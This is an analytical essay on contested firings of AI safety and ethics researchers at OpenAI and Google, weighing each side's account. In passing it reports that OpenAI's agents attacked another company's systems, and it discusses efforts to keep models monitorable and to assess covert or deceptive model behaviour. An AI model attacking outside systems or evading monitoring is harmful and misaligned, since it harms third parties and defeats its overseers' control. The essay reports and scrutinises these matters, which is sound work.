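OpenAI replied on Friday that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). If that is true, the letter leaves out something important about at least one of them. OpenAI did not describe the breach or say which of them it involved.

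### Korbak and his contact with METR

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or done wrong, or when, and he received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

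In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. They say Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies in place at the time. They add that the investigation was sensitive and that METR would not have trusted it without close communication.

His job is a good answer to any suggestion that he should not have been talking to METR, but a weaker answer to a complaint about what he told METR or how. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside group can still break rules about what to share and how to send it. In their carefully worded letter, the three say they do not *believe* they engaged with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. OpenAI's complaint is about procedures, so the two statements could both be accurate.

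OpenAI regularly gives METR confidential material and then controls what METR may publish, so the fact that some of the information was confidential does not settle the dispute either. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing of an earlier set of models, OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, because the company regards unpublished drafts as confidential. METR had seen the draft legitimately. Korbak's case therefore depends on whether METR was cleared to receive the particular information he passed on, and whether he used an approved route.

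The possibilities are not equally serious. He might have handed over records that OpenAI had decided to withhold, used a chat channel that the security team had not approved, or told the investigators candidly how managers were handling the inquiry. A company would dislike the last at least as much as the other two, but an independent investigator would particularly need to hear it.

OpenAI has not said which of these it means, if any. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the problem. The company has therefore nearly confirmed what Korbak's dismissal was about, but not his account of it. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR.

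### Balesni and the cross-company commitments

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on commitments that would keep their models monitorable. No company wants to give up a more powerful design if its rivals will use it, so the work required talking a lot with people outside OpenAI.

He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. In the letter, the three say he was coordinating with board members and senior executives and understood that senior people supported the work. He also checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

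Balesni did give documents to outsiders, but their contents remain in dispute. Like Aschenbrenner, who had removed one reference from his planning document, he decided for himself which details were sensitive. OpenAI may have judged differently. Even without the technical specifics, a proposal to limit unmonitorable designs could reveal quite a lot about the designs the company was considering. It would also matter who received the documents, because a rival could make commercial use of a hint that a safety researcher would hardly notice. The letter refers only to "external parties", which could mean a non-profit, a rival laboratory or both.

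His best defence is that his superiors knew. If an executive read the materials before they went out, or told him to go ahead, sharing them hardly seems a firing offence. Support for the general idea of cross-company commitments would not amount to approval of each document. His messages to his managers should show what kind of support he had, but he probably lost access to them along with his account.

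OpenAI has addressed the point that is easiest for it to concede, agreeing with the letter that keeping advanced models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It has not said whether board members and executives knew what Balesni was doing, whether his managers approved the materials, or which detail he should have removed.

The case is also unusual among disputed firings because OpenAI hardly contests the underlying concern. In their letter, the three say that "Jakub", apparently OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that monitorability is fragile and getting worse, and that he wants to prevent a race into unmonitorable designs. Balesni's goal was close to the company's declared policy. OpenAI could still have found him a nuisance, since an employee who holds a company to its stated aims can be more inconvenient than one who rejects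 them. But nobody has produced evidence that an executive wanted the work stopped.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang's case has no apparent connection with METR or with any leak. She says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her delegated access to the inbox so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her mail program combined the executive's messages with hers and did not show which inbox a message was meant for. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

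Almost every part of this should have left a record, including the first request to IT, the message to the executive, the second request and the emails she opened. If the records match her account, OpenAI fired her for an accident that was partly its own IT department's fault and that she reported at once. It would be hard to call that a breach of trust, let alone a significant one.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, which would be worse than an accident, at least for the group. If the logs show that Wang opened a series of confidential messages over several weeks, her explanation would not account for that, and a company would be right to worry about an employee who quietly read an executive's mail. But if "more than once" refers mainly to Korbak and Balesni, the statement does not contradict her. OpenAI has not said how many emails she opened, and it has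 neither confirmed nor denied that she reported the incident.

The date would also help show whether the email explains Wang's firing, but the letter does not give one. Wang says she reported the email herself, so OpenAI would not have needed an investigation to discover it. If OpenAI fired her within days, the email would be a natural explanation. If it had known for months and acted only when it was dismissing two of her colleagues, one would want to know what had changed.

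The first news reports were unfair to Wang, whatever the logs show. A widely shared summary of the Journal's story said OpenAI had fired all three for allegedly passing information to an AI safety group. She says OpenAI never accused her of that.

### The leak to The Information and the board-level memo

The three also deny two accusations that they say were circulating among staff, though OpenAI has not made them publicly. One is that they were the source for The Information's 1 September article about new, less monitorable designs. They write that they were not the source and do not know who was. They argue that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

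The denial is unambiguous, but the argument about motive is only moderately persuasive. Somebody who feared unmonitorable designs might well tell a journalist about one to put pressure on the company, but anyone negotiating a delicate agreement between rivals would have good reason to keep one company's plans out of the news. OpenAI would have been negligent not to look for the source, and the people who knew most about monitorability would have been obvious people to investigate first. An investigation that began with the article could have turned up their other dealings with outsiders. That would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once for apparently unrelated conduct, but neither side has said what started the investigation.

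The other rumour concerned a "shared board-level memo". The three write that nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond to "what we believe is a mistaken assumption". They do not say what the memo was about, who supposedly shared it, or with whom. This response is vaguer than their denial about the article. They may not know exactly what the rumour alleges, or they may recognise the memo and dispute only the conclusion people have drawn from it.

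If the memo was part of the case against them, their procedural complaint is serious, because OpenAI's policy calls for interviews before discipline. Relying on a document without asking the accused about it would be poor investigation, even if the conclusion was right. But an office rumour doesn't prove that the investigators relied on the memo, and if OpenAI never considered it relevant, it had no reason to ask about it.

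### Whether the rules were clear

OpenAI refers to "established company procedures" and "clear policies". The three say that OpenAI was developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation in real time. They also say that they followed the norms at the time, and that behaviour the company considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next.

The two descriptions may refer to different rules. Any employee would know OpenAI's general confidentiality rules, but the company had never let outside investigators go through its internal records after its own agents had attacked another company. Someone had to decide what METR could see, who could talk to it, and whether a quick answer in a chat counted as a disclosure. The general rules could have been clear while their application to METR changed from week to week.

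OpenAI's later publications slightly support the three's claim that the policies were still under development. OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September, several weeks after METR's report, and detailed terms for conversations between assessors and staff in November. If similar written terms had governed the summer's investigation, OpenAI could presumably have cited them in response to the claim. But companies often have unpublished internal instructions, and OpenAI may have sent Korbak an email in July that told him exactly what not to do.

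This argument helps Korbak most. The investigation did not cover Balesni's work on commitments, although the letter describes it as "similar territory". The argument does not help Wang, since everyone knows not to read an executive's email. She argues instead that the access was authorised and the click was accidental.

### OpenAI's reasons for caution

OpenAI had reasons to keep some information confidential that summer. Records of the attack might describe weaknesses in its systems that it had not yet repaired, or identify other victims. NPR reported that the company was still reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations whose systems they had affected. Those organisations had a right to hear from OpenAI first, and premature disclosure could have helped other attackers. The design of the Astra models was also commercially valuable.

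Letting in outside investigators makes this duty harder to carry out. The arrangement works only if the company can rely on its staff to respect the limits it has agreed with the investigators. If every engineer decides alone what METR should see, the company will be tempted to show METR less. An OpenAI manager could insist on strict discipline from the point of contact because they sincerely want independent evaluation. OpenAI made a general version of this argument when it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

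OpenAI said it dismissed the three only after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns and never has, and repeated this in the memo to staff. It praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and said it was deeply sad about the outcome.

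Some of the facts support OpenAI. Hundreds of its employees signed the letter on pacing, and it almost certainly did not dismiss them all. When Korbak criticised the company on 11 September, he also praised its tolerance. Outspokenness alone therefore does not explain why OpenAI dismissed these three. Their access distinguishes them more clearly, since two had unusually close contact with outsiders and one could read an executive's mail.

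Other facts support the three. By their accounts, OpenAI told two of them that the problem was their contact with safety organisations, which is close to their own explanation. Korbak says he got no written reason. All three belonged to a small group who had worked together before joining OpenAI, and all three had publicly warned about the risks of AI in the month before they were fired. Balesni concluded that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". But none of the three describes a particular warning that angered a particular manager, whereas Aschenbrenner could point to a memo, a reprimand and a remark that connected the two with his dismissal.

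Contact with outside safety organisations probably contributed to the firing of Korbak and Balesni, but that alone does not make it retaliation. OpenAI may have objected to a genuine breach during that contact, or it may have objected to the contact itself and looked for a breach to justify the firings. Whether the law protects a disclosure to an evaluator is a separate question. The best comparison would be with other employees who shared similar records with METR in July and August. The comparison for Wang would be with another employee who had opened a message in a delegated inbox, and there may never have been one.

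### The promised contracts with outside assessors

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much narrower access. On 9 October the company replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors and would announce details within weeks. On 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

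The first fear therefore did not come true. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo, where Balesni used to work, is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A company determined to keep outside safety organisations away would not have signed these agreements, although by November refusing would also have brought it a lot of bad publicity.

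The second fear was more accurate. Assessors are much less free than employees to talk to staff. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

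Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

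The attestation rule has a sensible reason behind it, since an engineer in a corridor may be mistaken and an assessor could do real harm by publishing the mistake as a fact about OpenAI. But the rule also gives the company control over the informal candour that makes talking to employees worthwhile. Von Arx argued for interviews on the grounds that staff point out what investigators are missing. An employee who has to be on an approved list and knows that managers will hear about an unscheduled approach is likely to tell investigators less.

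Korbak said on X that the announcement showed that Altman's "employee-like access" was "just an awkward overpromise". OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of partners, but agreed that it fell short of what Altman had promised.

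The restrictions suggest that OpenAI regards unsupervised conversation between its staff and evaluators as a risk to be managed, which fits with what Korbak and Balesni say they were told when they were dismissed. This doesn't show that the firings caused the restrictions. OpenAI could have planned to limit access all along, and lawyers often narrow a chief executive's promise on X when they write the contract. It also doesn't show that Korbak broke a rule in the summer, because nobody has said that the November terms applied then.

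California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state obtains internal documents through the lawsuit, they might include instructions about what staff could tell METR.

### The effect on remaining staff

Some of the letter's claims about the people who still work at OpenAI are predictions. The three write that a catastrophe becomes more likely if researchers no longer feel able to raise safety issues or work closely with outsiders. Wang's warning that anyone who raises concerns "could be next" is also a prediction.

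The three say that communications about their dismissal "have made our former colleagues afraid to speak", and that the firings "are chilling" OpenAI's open culture. They probably know something about this, because they were plainly hearing from people inside the company. Wang wrote that employees were being told vague rumours to discredit the three. But their claim is second-hand. They name no colleague and describe no one who stayed silent or cancelled a meeting with an evaluator. They also had an interest in making the claim, because it presented their own grievance as a danger to the public, though that doesn't make it false.

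Forlini found that people were debating the firings inside OpenAI as well as on social media, so at least some staff were still willing to discuss them. But an employee who complains to a friend about the treatment of three colleagues might still decide not to send the next worrying test result to METR.

OpenAI could measure some of this by comparing how many concerns people reported through its internal channels before and after October, though a rise might mean only that staff had more to worry about. It could also run an anonymous survey. The outside assessors will see how readily people talk to them, but the approved lists will make this hard to interpret, because an engineer who says nothing may be afraid or may not be on a list.

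Employees will probably be somewhat cautious for now, even if all three dismissals were justified. They have heard that the company fired colleagues for breaking clear policies, but not which policies or how. Those who deal with evaluators can't tell whether they have been doing the same thing. Without discussing individuals, OpenAI could publish the rules that applied to contact with METR in July and August, with their dates, so that staff would know what was allowed at the time.

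## Google, 2020 and 2021: Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months, more than three years before OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. Timnit Gebru's job ended on 2 December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google fired Margaret Mitchell on 19 February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files to outside accounts.

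Gebru and Mitchell had helped write a paper about the harms of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing. They were concerned about the biased and abusive language that models pick up from the web, data sets too big for anyone to check, and the energy used in training. These are safety concerns in the broad sense, different from the fears of theft and lost control at OpenAI. Gebru wrote in 2016 that she was not worried about machines taking over the world, but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community." She and Mitchell had also complained for years about how Google treated women and Black employees, and those complaints are hard to separate from their concerns about language models in what followed.

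### The paper and the order to withdraw it

Gebru was known for research showing that face-analysis software was nearly perfect on white men but often failed on Black women. She joined Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Mitchell, who had founded it. Their manager, Samy Bengio, reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president, who reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division.

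In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, decided to write a paper about the ethics of language models. Mitchell, three more Google researchers and one of Bender's graduate students joined them. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because a language model, like a parrot, repeats bad language without knowing what it implies. The paper surveyed earlier studies, contained no new experiments, and mentioned BERT, a Google language model used in the company's search engine, more than a dozen times. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

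Google's managers had plenty of warning about the paper. Gebru told the communications department about the project, and when she told Dean in October, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, Vice reported.

On 19 November Kacholia called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper, but told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. According to Gebru's notes, its criticisms were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she could revise the paper. The following Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm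 that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

Dean gave Google's reasons in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers from several departments had then found it below Google's standard. According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored newer research on making them efficient, and it raised the problem of bias without covering recent work on reducing it.

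The complaint about the deadline is weak. Google employees who had organised a mass walkout in 2018 collected data on internal reviews and found that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. If those figures are right, managers held this paper to a deadline they often didn't enforce for others.

Dean may have been right about the missing research, but researchers normally deal with missing citations by adding them, and Gebru had asked for the chance to do that. Kacholia's alternative of removing the Google names would have allowed the paper to appear with all its gaps. In a version of his email that he posted publicly, Dean wrote that the gaps "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it", according to SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’*. A company may reasonably refuse to put its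 name on work it considers poor, but it might also refuse to put its name on good work that criticised a technology it was about to sell.

### Two emails and Google's reply

On Tuesday 1 December, while on holiday, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. This email had not been published when Data Center Dynamics covered the dispute, and its wording is known only from the two sides' accounts.

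Gebru sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab that included her team. She described the order to retract the paper and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". She advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference", and to think about how to put pressure on the company from outside. She also mentioned that she and a colleague had once hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google.

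The next night one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia, which she posted on Twitter. Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reprints it. Kacholia refused the first two conditions and wrote "we are accepting your resignation". She added that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru's employment ended that day.

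### Resignation or firing

Google's reading relies on the first email. Dean told staff that Gebru had written that if Google did not meet her demands, "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru's own account is similar. She told Bloomberg she had said she would resign after a transition period if Google did not address her concerns (Kahn, 2020, *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*). Google did not meet her conditions, so on this reading she had resigned.

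Gebru answered on Twitter that she "hadn't resigned". She had asked for "simple conditions first" and said she would respond after her holiday. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had wanted to negotiate "a last date" then, but that Google cut off her access before she returned. Bengio, who would normally know if one of his team leaders had quit, did not know of any resignation.

Both descriptions are incomplete. "Simple conditions" understates an ultimatum, but Dean left out more. He did not tell staff that Google had moved up her departure date, or that it had done so because of her message to the mailing list. Anyone who read only his email would have thought she left on her own terms.

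Vice wrote that California law treats workers as fired if they give notice for a certain date and the employer then ends the job at once, "as Gebru was". That is roughly the rule for unemployment benefits, but Gebru had not given a date. California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, the state's guide for the officials who decide benefit claims, has several rules that come close to her situation:

- If an employee gives notice and the employer ends the job sooner, the exit becomes a discharge if the employee loses wages. In one case a worker gave notice on 24 October for 15 November, and the employer let her work only until 31 October. The appeals board held that the employer had discharged her. Had it paid her until 15 November, she would have quit.
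- An employer may take a "clear and unequivocal" resignation at face value.
- A resignation can depend on something the employer controls. One worker resigned with effect from whenever her employer found a replacement. When the employer gave her duties to other staff and told her not to come back, the board still held that she had quit.
- If each side reasonably but mistakenly thinks that the other ended the job, it is neither a quit nor a discharge.

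The case of the worker awaiting a replacement is the most useful to Google because, like Gebru, she had left her departure date open. But she had definitely resigned, whereas Gebru had made her resignation depend on Google's answer.

The California Court of Appeal (2014) decided a case closer to Gebru's. Kelley, an employee on leave from Merle Norman, insisted on conditions for returning that the company had no duty to accept, and the company treated her as having quit. The court ruled for Kelley, holding that Merle Norman should have ordered her back to work without the conditions, according to Seyfarth's employment law guide, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Google could similarly have told Gebru that it refused her conditions and asked whether she still meant to leave. But her threat to leave was more explicit than Kelley's, so Google would have had a better argument than Merle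 Norman.

CalChamber Alert's *Terminating Employee Who Has Given Two Weeks’ Notice* (2015) cautions that the benefits test does not determine whether someone quit when that question arises in another setting, such as a wrongful termination claim.

"Firing" is nevertheless the better word for what happened on 2 December. Gebru had said that she would leave later if Google refused her terms. Google refused them, chose the date itself and gave her conduct as the reason for the hurry. She might have left a few weeks later anyway, or she might have come back from holiday, talked to Bengio and stayed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, avoided both words in a memo to staff a week later, writing that Gebru had "left Google unhappily" (The Week, 2020).

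### Why Google did not wait

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of a leak and denied that his complaint contributed to his firing. At Google, Kacholia cited an email from Gebru that was itself a complaint. Google's own message therefore shows that something in that email helped cause Gebru's immediate removal, and no one has established such a link in the OpenAI cases. It is less clear whether Google objected to the complaint or to how she made it.

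Google can argue that it objected to how Gebru raised her concerns. Gebru, a manager, had told a large group of colleagues that the company's diversity work was pointless. Dean told staff that she had asked hundreds of them to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and he asked them not to stop. This is a harsh but recognisable summary of her email, in which she told people to stop writing documents and look for ways of holding leaders accountable instead. Many companies would reprimand a manager for such a message, but Google removed her within a day without first asking her about it.

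Gebru's email was mostly about discrimination and the handling of the paper, with almost nothing about the dangers of language models. If it was the real reason, Google punished her for complaining about how it treated its staff, rather than to suppress a warning about AI. Two weeks later, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she did not think "the end result was just about this paper" and that she was still trying to work out what had happened.

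Gebru had a long history of conflict with management. She joined the 2018 walkout two months after she arrived. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document alleging that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags". She and another woman had warned Dean about a male researcher previously accused of sexual harassment, and his lawyers later accused the two women of defamation. When Gebru wanted to become a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew she could get fired. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided technical subjects for fear of an argument about race or gender. Gebru said the heated dispute he had in mind had been productive.

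Google employees also suggested commercial motives. One who knew the review process said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others thought responsible AI groups elsewhere in Google, which worked more closely with product teams, resented the paper as an intrusion. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Google told him that managers had been so secretive with their feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. They evidently distrusted her before she wrote to the mailing list.

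### Margaret Mitchell and the files

Mitchell stayed at Google after Gebru left and publicly criticised it. In January 2021, after Pichai met leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted sarcastically about people who alienate Black women and then look for other Black people to like them, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

On 19 January Google locked Mitchell out of her account. The company told VentureBeat that its security systems lock accounts automatically when they detect a risk, and that they had detected one account sharing thousands of "exfiltrated" files (files moved out of an organisation without permission) with "multiple external accounts". Google fired her a month later, after investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, and that the material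 included confidential business documents and "private data of other employees". A research director and a company lawyer told Mitchell's team at a hastily called meeting, with little explanation, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. TNW (2021) reported that, according to Gebru, Mitchell got the news at her personal email address.

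The usual explanation for the files, that Mitchell was gathering evidence about Google's treatment of Gebru, came from unnamed sources, although it is often presented as her own defence. According to Fox Business' *Google investigates ethical AI team member over handling of sensitive data*, Axios first reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Simonite's sources inside Google said that a script had retrieved notes she had kept in her work email about allegedly discriminatory incidents. Mitchell did not respond to a request for comment on the day of her firing. Her lawyers later said in a press release that she was fired after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

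The unnamed sources and Google may be describing the same act. A team leader's mailbox contains business plans, performance reviews and complaints from colleagues, so a script that copied messages about discrimination would probably have copied other people's private data too. If so, Google's stated reason for the dismissal was true, though "exfiltration" sounds more like espionage than a worried employee copying her own notes.

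Mitchell had reason to want copies. After Google dismissed Gebru, she wanted to post her message to the mailing list but could no longer open her account. The public read the message only because someone else gave it to Platformer. An employee dismissed the same way would lose access to her best evidence just when she needed it. She could have a lawyer demand that the company preserve its records, but she would have to trust the company to search them honestly.

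Google had a reasonable case as well. Its security staff couldn't have told from the logs whether Mitchell wanted the files for a lawyer or a competitor. The colleagues whose data she took had not agreed to it, and some may have confided in her. Taking a few dozen messages would have been easier to defend than taking thousands of files. Google has never said who controlled the "multiple external accounts". If they belonged to Mitchell and her lawyer, she showed some restraint, but if any belonged to journalists or friends, she spread private information about her colleagues.

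If an automatic alarm did start the investigation, managers were probably not looking for an excuse to fire Mitchell, but they could still have punished her more severely than they would have punished someone else. Google has fired other employees on data security grounds. In November 2019 it dismissed four for "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies", according to a company memo that Fortune (2019) published. In 2022 it cited data security again when it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said that one of its chatbots was sentient. But the 2019 dismissals also led to accusations of retaliation, so they are a poor comparison. A better one would be an employee with no grievance who had copied a mailbox before changing jobs.

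If the reports about the script are right, Mitchell's concern did help cause her firing, because without her grievance she would have had no reason to copy the files and Google would have had no breach to punish. But the firing would be retaliation only if Google would have punished a less troublesome employee less severely for the same breach, and no one outside the company has the records to check that.

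### Protest, apologies and new rules

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition calling Gebru's exit "unprecedented research censorship" and an act of retaliation. In January, Fortune (2021) gave a lower total of nearly 6,000, including about 2,700 employees. Gebru's former team wrote to Pichai to demand an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. AI News (2021) reported that David Baker, an engineering director who had worked at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, resigned in protest. Bengio left in April 2021 for a job at Apple. His farewell email did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, according to Fortune (2021), so it is a guess that he left because of them.

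The protest spread beyond Google. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

In his December memo, Pichai had apologised for the doubts that Gebru's departure raised among staff and promised a review. On 19 February, the day it fired Mitchell, Google announced that the review was over but did not release the findings. Dean told staff he was sorry the company had not handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity", but he did not withdraw his claim that she had resigned or his criticism of the paper.

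Google also began to grade executives on diversity, added human resources staff and introduced a procedure for sensitive departures. NDTV described these changes as an acknowledgement of fault. The executive grading almost directly addressed one of Gebru's complaints to the mailing list, that there was "zero accountability" for leaders who hired few women. The day before, Google had put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021).

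Researchers had asked for freedom, but Dean instead promised them firmer guidance on Google's priorities. A Google source said this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that lawyers had altered another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported, and compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

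### The paper's publication and reception

The conference's reviewers accepted "Stochastic Parrots", and it appeared in the proceedings in March 2021 under four names. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists them as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. The other three Google researchers were not listed.

Many AI researchers who had read the leaked draft found it uncontroversial and unremarkable. One academic called it "middle of the road". In May 2021 Google presented a new language model, LaMDA, and one of its vice presidents, Eli Collins, wrote that such models could end up "internalizing biases, mirroring hateful speech, or replicating misleading information", The Verge reported. These risks were among the paper's main warnings. Bender objected that Google was still vague about what it did to prevent the harm.

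The concern about bias and abusive language was therefore sound, and Google acknowledged this within six months of Gebru's exit. The paper's reception is weaker evidence for its claims about energy, because reviewers can accept a survey despite a gap in its citations, and Dean could have been right that newer models needed less power than the paper implied.

The paper's acceptance also makes it less likely that Google ordered a retraction solely because the paper was poor. But the reviewers judged only the text, and did not know what Kacholia and Dean had said to each other in November. The paper's quality also cannot show whether Gebru resigned, make her message to a mailing list acceptable, or justify retaliation against her. Its reception matters even less in Mitchell's case, because Google fired her over files it said she had taken in January.

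## OpenAI, early 2026: Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. The company told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She calls the accusation false. She had opposed OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI says it did not fire her over any issue she had raised.

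The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal on 10 February, about a month after it happened, and nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from that article. Beiermeister and OpenAI each gave the paper a short statement. Most of the rest, including what she had objected to and when OpenAI fired her, comes from people the Journal did not name.

### Her job and her objections

Beiermeister's team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products and developed the related safeguards. She had previously worked on youth safety and election integrity at Meta, according to *Ryan Beiermeister*, her speaker biography for the start-up conference Slush. News reports reasonably called her a safety executive, but her job was to prevent the misuse of products already on sale or about to be. Aschenbrenner and Korbak, by contrast, were researchers who worried about much more powerful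 systems.

Altman announced the text-only "adult mode" on X in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI first planned to launch it in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Altman had not told his own staff before he posted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so the executive in charge of product policy may have learned of it at the same time as the public.

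OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the feature. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that AI platforms for adult content had taken 14.5 per cent of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5 per cent a year earlier. xAI had already given its Grok chatbot a highly sexualised anime character called Ani.

The Journal's sources said Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed adult mode. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that Beiermeister also thought OpenAI's guardrails against child-exploitation content were too weak and that the company was not doing enough to keep adult material from teenagers. No email or memo from her making these points has appeared.

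It is also unclear when she objected. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* places the firing "right after" she opposed adult mode, but the other summaries of the Journal's article say only that she had objected beforehand. If she objected when Altman made his announcement, OpenAI fired her nearly three months later.

### The two statements

Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said she had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised there, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

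Both statements could be true. If a colleague made a mistaken complaint and OpenAI sincerely believed it, Beiermeister did not discriminate against anyone and her views on adult mode had nothing to do with her dismissal.

In the statements quoted by the press, Beiermeister does not say that OpenAI fired her for opposing adult mode. By contrast, Aschenbrenner, Gebru and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn all attributed their firings to their own complaints or their outside safety work. The suggestion that Beiermeister was fired for her opposition comes from commentators and from how the Journal placed the facts side by side. Landymore called the firing "shady". Tech Brew included it in an article about people leaving AI companies over ethical concerns, although she had not chosen to leave. She may well think that OpenAI retaliated against her and have reasons not to say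 so.

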